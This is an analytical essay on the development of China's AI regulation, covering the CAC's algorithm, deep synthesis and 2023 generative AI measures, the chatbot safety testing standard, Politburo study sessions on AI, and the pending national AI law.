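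The guiding opinions may echo Xi's 2018 speech, but the resemblance is weaker in Chinese than in DigiChina's English translation. The translation has "safe, reliable" in one place and "secure and controllable" in another, which together look like the stock phrase. The Chinese word translated as "reliable" is 可信 (trustworthy), whereas the stock phrase uses 可靠. "Secure and controllable" (安全可控) is a common official term that also appears in the 2017 Plan.

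### What the CAC cites

Article 1 of the algorithm rules lists four legal bases: the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the State Council's rules on internet information services. The deep synthesis rules (2022) list the same four.

In the CAC's published answers on the algorithm rules (2022), officials cited the Central Committee's outline of December 2020, the three laws and the guiding opinions. They also named the harms they had in mind: discrimination by algorithm, addiction, and "big data killing the familiar" (大数据杀熟), the popular term for charging loyal customers more. They did not mention the 2018 session or the 2017 Plan. Sheehan found that an article accompanying the deep synthesis rules also refers to the Central Committee's call for rules on deepfakes.

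The CAC cited the outline as its party authority and did not mention the 2018 session. That omission is more significant than it would be if the CAC had cited no party authority at all.

### Were the rules imposed from the top?

Sheehan argues that China's AI rules came mostly from the work of mid-level officials, scholars, engineers, journalists and company researchers, not from top-down edicts. The CAC knows how to control content but has less expertise in the law and technology of AI, so it relies on outsiders. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation, and some of them draft parts of the text. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus, to other ministries, to the public, and back to the ministries.

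Sheehan also doubts that Xi was directly involved in the AI rules. Xi does manage some matters closely, such as the "zero Covid" lockdowns and the cancelled share offering of the finance company Ant Group. But state media, which often describe him as directing policy in other areas, have not done so for the AI rules. The rules also lack the uncompromising style typical of his interventions. Sheehan takes Xi's 2018 call for safe, reliable and controllable AI as a high-level goal whose details were left to others. Xi sets the "direction of travel", and no official will make a decision that directly contradicts his stated wishes.

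The December 2020 outline is the main difficulty for this view, because the Central Committee named both subjects in it and the CAC published drafts on them within 14 months. Sheehan answers that the CAC had worked on both for years and got them onto the Central Committee's list itself. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since no public record shows who proposed the wording. Even if the CAC did, the Central Committee's approval made the regulator's project a party decision that other ministries had to respect.

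The CAC is also hard to place on either side of the argument because it is both a government regulator and, under another name, the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. Even when it acts on its own initiative, it is close to the central leadership.

Sheehan's argument is convincing on riders' working conditions, the term "deep synthesis" and the design of the registry, all of which can be traced to sources outside the leadership. It is weaker on the rules about content. By 2018, Party newspapers and regulators had concluded that platforms could not be neutral about values, and Xi endorsed that position in January 2019. After that, no regulator could have written rules that let Toutiao's algorithm recommend articles based only on readers' interests. The argument is partly convincing on the monopoly clause, because the market regulator was then taking part in a wider crackdown on big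 companies that Xi's "common prosperity" campaign had helped to drive.

The 2018 session plays a small part in any version of this account. Officials who wish not to contradict Xi need only avoid what he has ruled out, and his call for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable ruled out very little. It would have been equally compatible with a voluntary code, a licensing system or no rules on recommendation algorithms at all.

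## The generative AI measures of 2023 and the second Politburo session on AI

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed the deep synthesis rules in November 2022. By April 2023 the CAC had published a draft of new rules for generative AI, although the deep synthesis rules already covered most of it.

According to Sheehan, officials thought the deep synthesis rules inadequate because they had written them with deepfakes in mind and relied heavily on labels. A label can warn people that a video is fake, but it is less useful for a chatbot that writes fluent text on any subject. The rules also applied only to services provided over the internet, so they did not cover programs that run offline. In the new draft, the CAC covered almost the same applications but gave more attention to text and to training data, the material a model learns from.

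### From the April draft to the July measures

The CAC published the draft measures on 11 April 2023, and DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) has the text in Chinese and English. The final version is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Its text is in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

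| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content "shall be true and accurate" | Art. 4: take effective steps, suited to the service, to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Art. 7: be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: take effective steps to increase the same four qualities |
| Research and non-public use | Art. 2: names research and development | Art. 2: exempt if there is no service to the public |
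| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: all public services, before launch | Art. 17: services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Art. 15: filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Art. 14: stop it, remove it, correct the model and report to regulators, with no three-month limit |
| Innovation | Art. 3: one sentence of support | Arts. 3, 5 and 6: a guiding principle and a list of state support |
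| Fine set by the rules themselves | Art. 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: none |
| Issued by | the CAC | the CAC and six other bodies |

The change to the accuracy requirement mattered most to companies, because no developer knew how to completely prevent language models from producing false statements. A single wrong answer could have put a provider in breach under the draft, whereas the final measures require providers to make an effort and show some improvement.

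The change of scope may be smaller than the English translation suggests. In DigiChina's translation, the draft applies to research, development and use "and to" the provision of public services. The Chinese sentence can also mean that the draft applies only to those who develop or use such products to serve the public. The final version clearly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop and use generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China.

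In Articles 5 and 6, the regulators promised support for innovation in algorithms and chips, shared computing power, public platforms for training data, and the orderly release of government data. These provisions place no burden on companies, and the draft had almost nothing like them.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) signed the generative AI measures fourth, after the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) and the education ministry. It had not signed the algorithm rules or the deep synthesis rules. The regulators also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the measures' legal bases, which fits MOST's involvement. Sheehan had expected the ministry to gain influence as regulation reached the training of models, but the measures don't cover research unless the result goes to the public.

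The CAC's lone signature on the draft means little, because it had also published its two earlier drafts alone. The NDRC's second place matters more. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan point out in a history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as a measure of a ministry's influence.

The political requirements barely changed. Output must still uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the final list of forbidden material now includes content that harms the nation's image. Providers remain responsible, as producers of online content, for what their systems generate. They must also label images and video, protect what users type in, handle complaints and keep minors from becoming addicted.

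### How filing came close to licensing

The measures require a security assessment and a filing with the algorithm registry. Article 23 deals separately with services that need a permit under another law, so the filing is still not formally a licence.

For chatbots, the CAC has done much more than check that the forms are complete. The Carnegie Endowment history describes special CAC teams that audited models, mainly for how reliably they gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. It also describes the CAC as "approving" applications. Filings covered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Regulators can order a provider that breaks the measures to suspend its service. Because officials test a product as part of the filing and can shut down a service that has not filed, filing differs from a licence mostly in name.

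The test is in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The standard builds on a February 2024 technical document and is meant to support filing, testing and evaluation. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern socialist values, nine discrimination, five commercial violations and seven the rights of others. The last two, inaccurate and useless answers, apply to services such as medical or financial information.

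| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample or question bank | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | random samples before and after collection | no use of the source if more than 5% is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data for each medium | at least 98% acceptable |
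| The model's output | a bank of 2,000 questions | at least 90% free of all 31 risks |

A provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model should refuse to answer. According to a compliance guide by Tech Jack Solutions, a weaker source than the standard, the model must refuse at least 95% of them to pass. The second contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider cannot pass by having its model avoid everything to do with China.

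The standard demands much less truthfulness than the April draft did. For an ordinary chatbot, it calls for technical measures to reduce errors, and a wrong answer counts against the 90% requirement only if it falls under one of the other risks. Of the 31 risks, 17 concern political content or discrimination. Each of these needs at least 50 test questions, while each of the others needs at least 20.

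The "T" in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to comply. The organisations that drafted it included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the largest providers helped set the requirements for their own services. In its introduction to the translation, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

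### What moved the text

On 28 April 2023, 17 days after the draft came out, the Politburo held an ordinary working meeting on the economy, not a study session. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) has one sentence on AI, between the text on electric vehicles and consumer demand. The members called for attention to artificial general intelligence, an environment friendly to innovation, and risk prevention.

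Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so the Politburo may not have meant machines that match humans at everything.

The meeting came early enough to affect the July text, and the regulators paired innovation with risk much as the meeting had. But nobody could have inferred from that one sentence that the CAC should exempt research, drop the three-month deadline, or ask companies to "increase" accuracy rather than ensure it.

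Criticism from outside the government better explains those changes. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, and according to the Carnegie Endowment history, many of their suggestions appear in the final version. Large companies lobbied more quietly for similar changes. The most prominent was Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft. Sheehan had described the debate while it was still going on, so this account does not rest only on hindsight. The public record does not show how much influence the scholars and the companies each had, because both wanted much the same thing.

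The economy helps explain why the CAC listened. In 2021, when growth was 8.4%, the leadership was willing to wipe out most of the private tutoring industry. Growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which the party loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. The generative AI measures fit this cycle well, but the evidence for it comes from only a few periods. Economic and technological confidence also rose and fell together until 2025, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

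The Politburo's sentence probably worked as permission, giving the NDRC and the critics something authoritative to cite and making it safer for the CAC to retreat. Within weeks, the Beijing city government, which hosts many of China's leading AI companies, issued plans to pool computing power and release more public data for training, as Heide describes. Article 6 resembles those plans far more closely than it does anything the Politburo published.

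Article 3 of the measures gives development and security equal weight and combines the promotion of innovation with governance by law. The 2018 readout had no such formula, so on paper security ranks higher in the measures. But the regulators reached this balance by adding development to a text about control, whereas Xi's speech was mainly about development and also mentioned risk. The closest earlier wording is in the Expert Committee's 2019 Principles, which refer to coordinating development and governance. Neither the draft nor the final measures contain the stock phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", and the opening article of each cites only laws and regulations as its basis.

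### The study session of April 2025

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. The readout, which CSET translated, shows how much of the 2018 guidance had lasted.

At the second Politburo session on AI, Xi repeated much of what he had said in 2018. He again called AI a strategic technology leading a new technological revolution, asked for breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and praised China's data and large market. He also repeated his call for laws and ethical rules, and for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable.

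Xi made more specific demands on technology than before, now naming high-end chips and foundational software. A closing passage covered international cooperation and help for developing countries. On governance, Xi added that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as unprecedented opportunities, and that China should build systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies.

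In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of short comments, specialists disagreed about how much this changed. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how consistent the readout was with earlier party messages, given how far the technology had moved. The readout did not mention language models, generative AI or superintelligence. Toner also noted that Zheng's field was computer vision and pattern recognition, not the areas then booming.

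Scott Singer described the remark about unprecedented risks as Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Singer interpreted the new systems as concrete instructions and expected regulation to follow soon.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, took a position between these two. They agreed that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and thought it unusual for such a readout to include a whole paragraph on safety. But they found that the 2021 Ethical Norms and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025 already contained similar monitoring and emergency mechanisms. Standards bodies also had detailed work plans already, so it was unclear whether the speech would speed anything up. They concluded that it "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

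The safety paragraph in the later readout is no longer than the one from 2018, but the readout is much shorter overall, so governance takes up a larger share of it. Xi again did not name a specific danger, ministry or deadline.

Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the record best. As in 2018, even the most concrete request had precedents. Regulators also had little need to wait for the speech. The authorities issued the technical standard for chatbots on the day of the session, after more than a year of drafts.

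### The laws Xi asked for

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a general AI law for submission to the legislature that year. Sheehan reported that Chinese scholars expected it to build on the existing rules and cover AI as a whole. The government then postponed the plan. The Carnegie Endowment history links the delay to the same concern for growth that had softened the generative AI measures, and describes a shift to gradual changes in the existing rules.

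One such change came in October 2025, when the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law with effect from January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It puts AI governance in national law, which ranks above ministerial rules, but it imposes no obligations on companies.

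Officials took up the general law again in 2026. In March the justice minister, He Rong, promised faster research on AI legislation. 信報財經新聞's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that at the end of July the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, spoke of speeding up work on the AI law and dealing with AI's effects on the economy and employment.

Another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, gave the fullest statement at a press conference on 3 November 2026. According to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, Wang said the government would draw on its experience so far to speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. It would also move faster on separate legislation for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, with safety standards and ethical rules for a system's whole life cycle. Wang gave no date in that account, and Caixin noted that China still had no single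 national law on AI. NDRC officials at the press conference also promised to expand the use of AI across industries as a source of growth, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

The general law has thus missed the 2025 date in the State Council's 2017 timetable, although regulations and ethical norms existed by then. Three days after Wang spoke, the legislature's standing committee ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and ratified an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the measures adopted.
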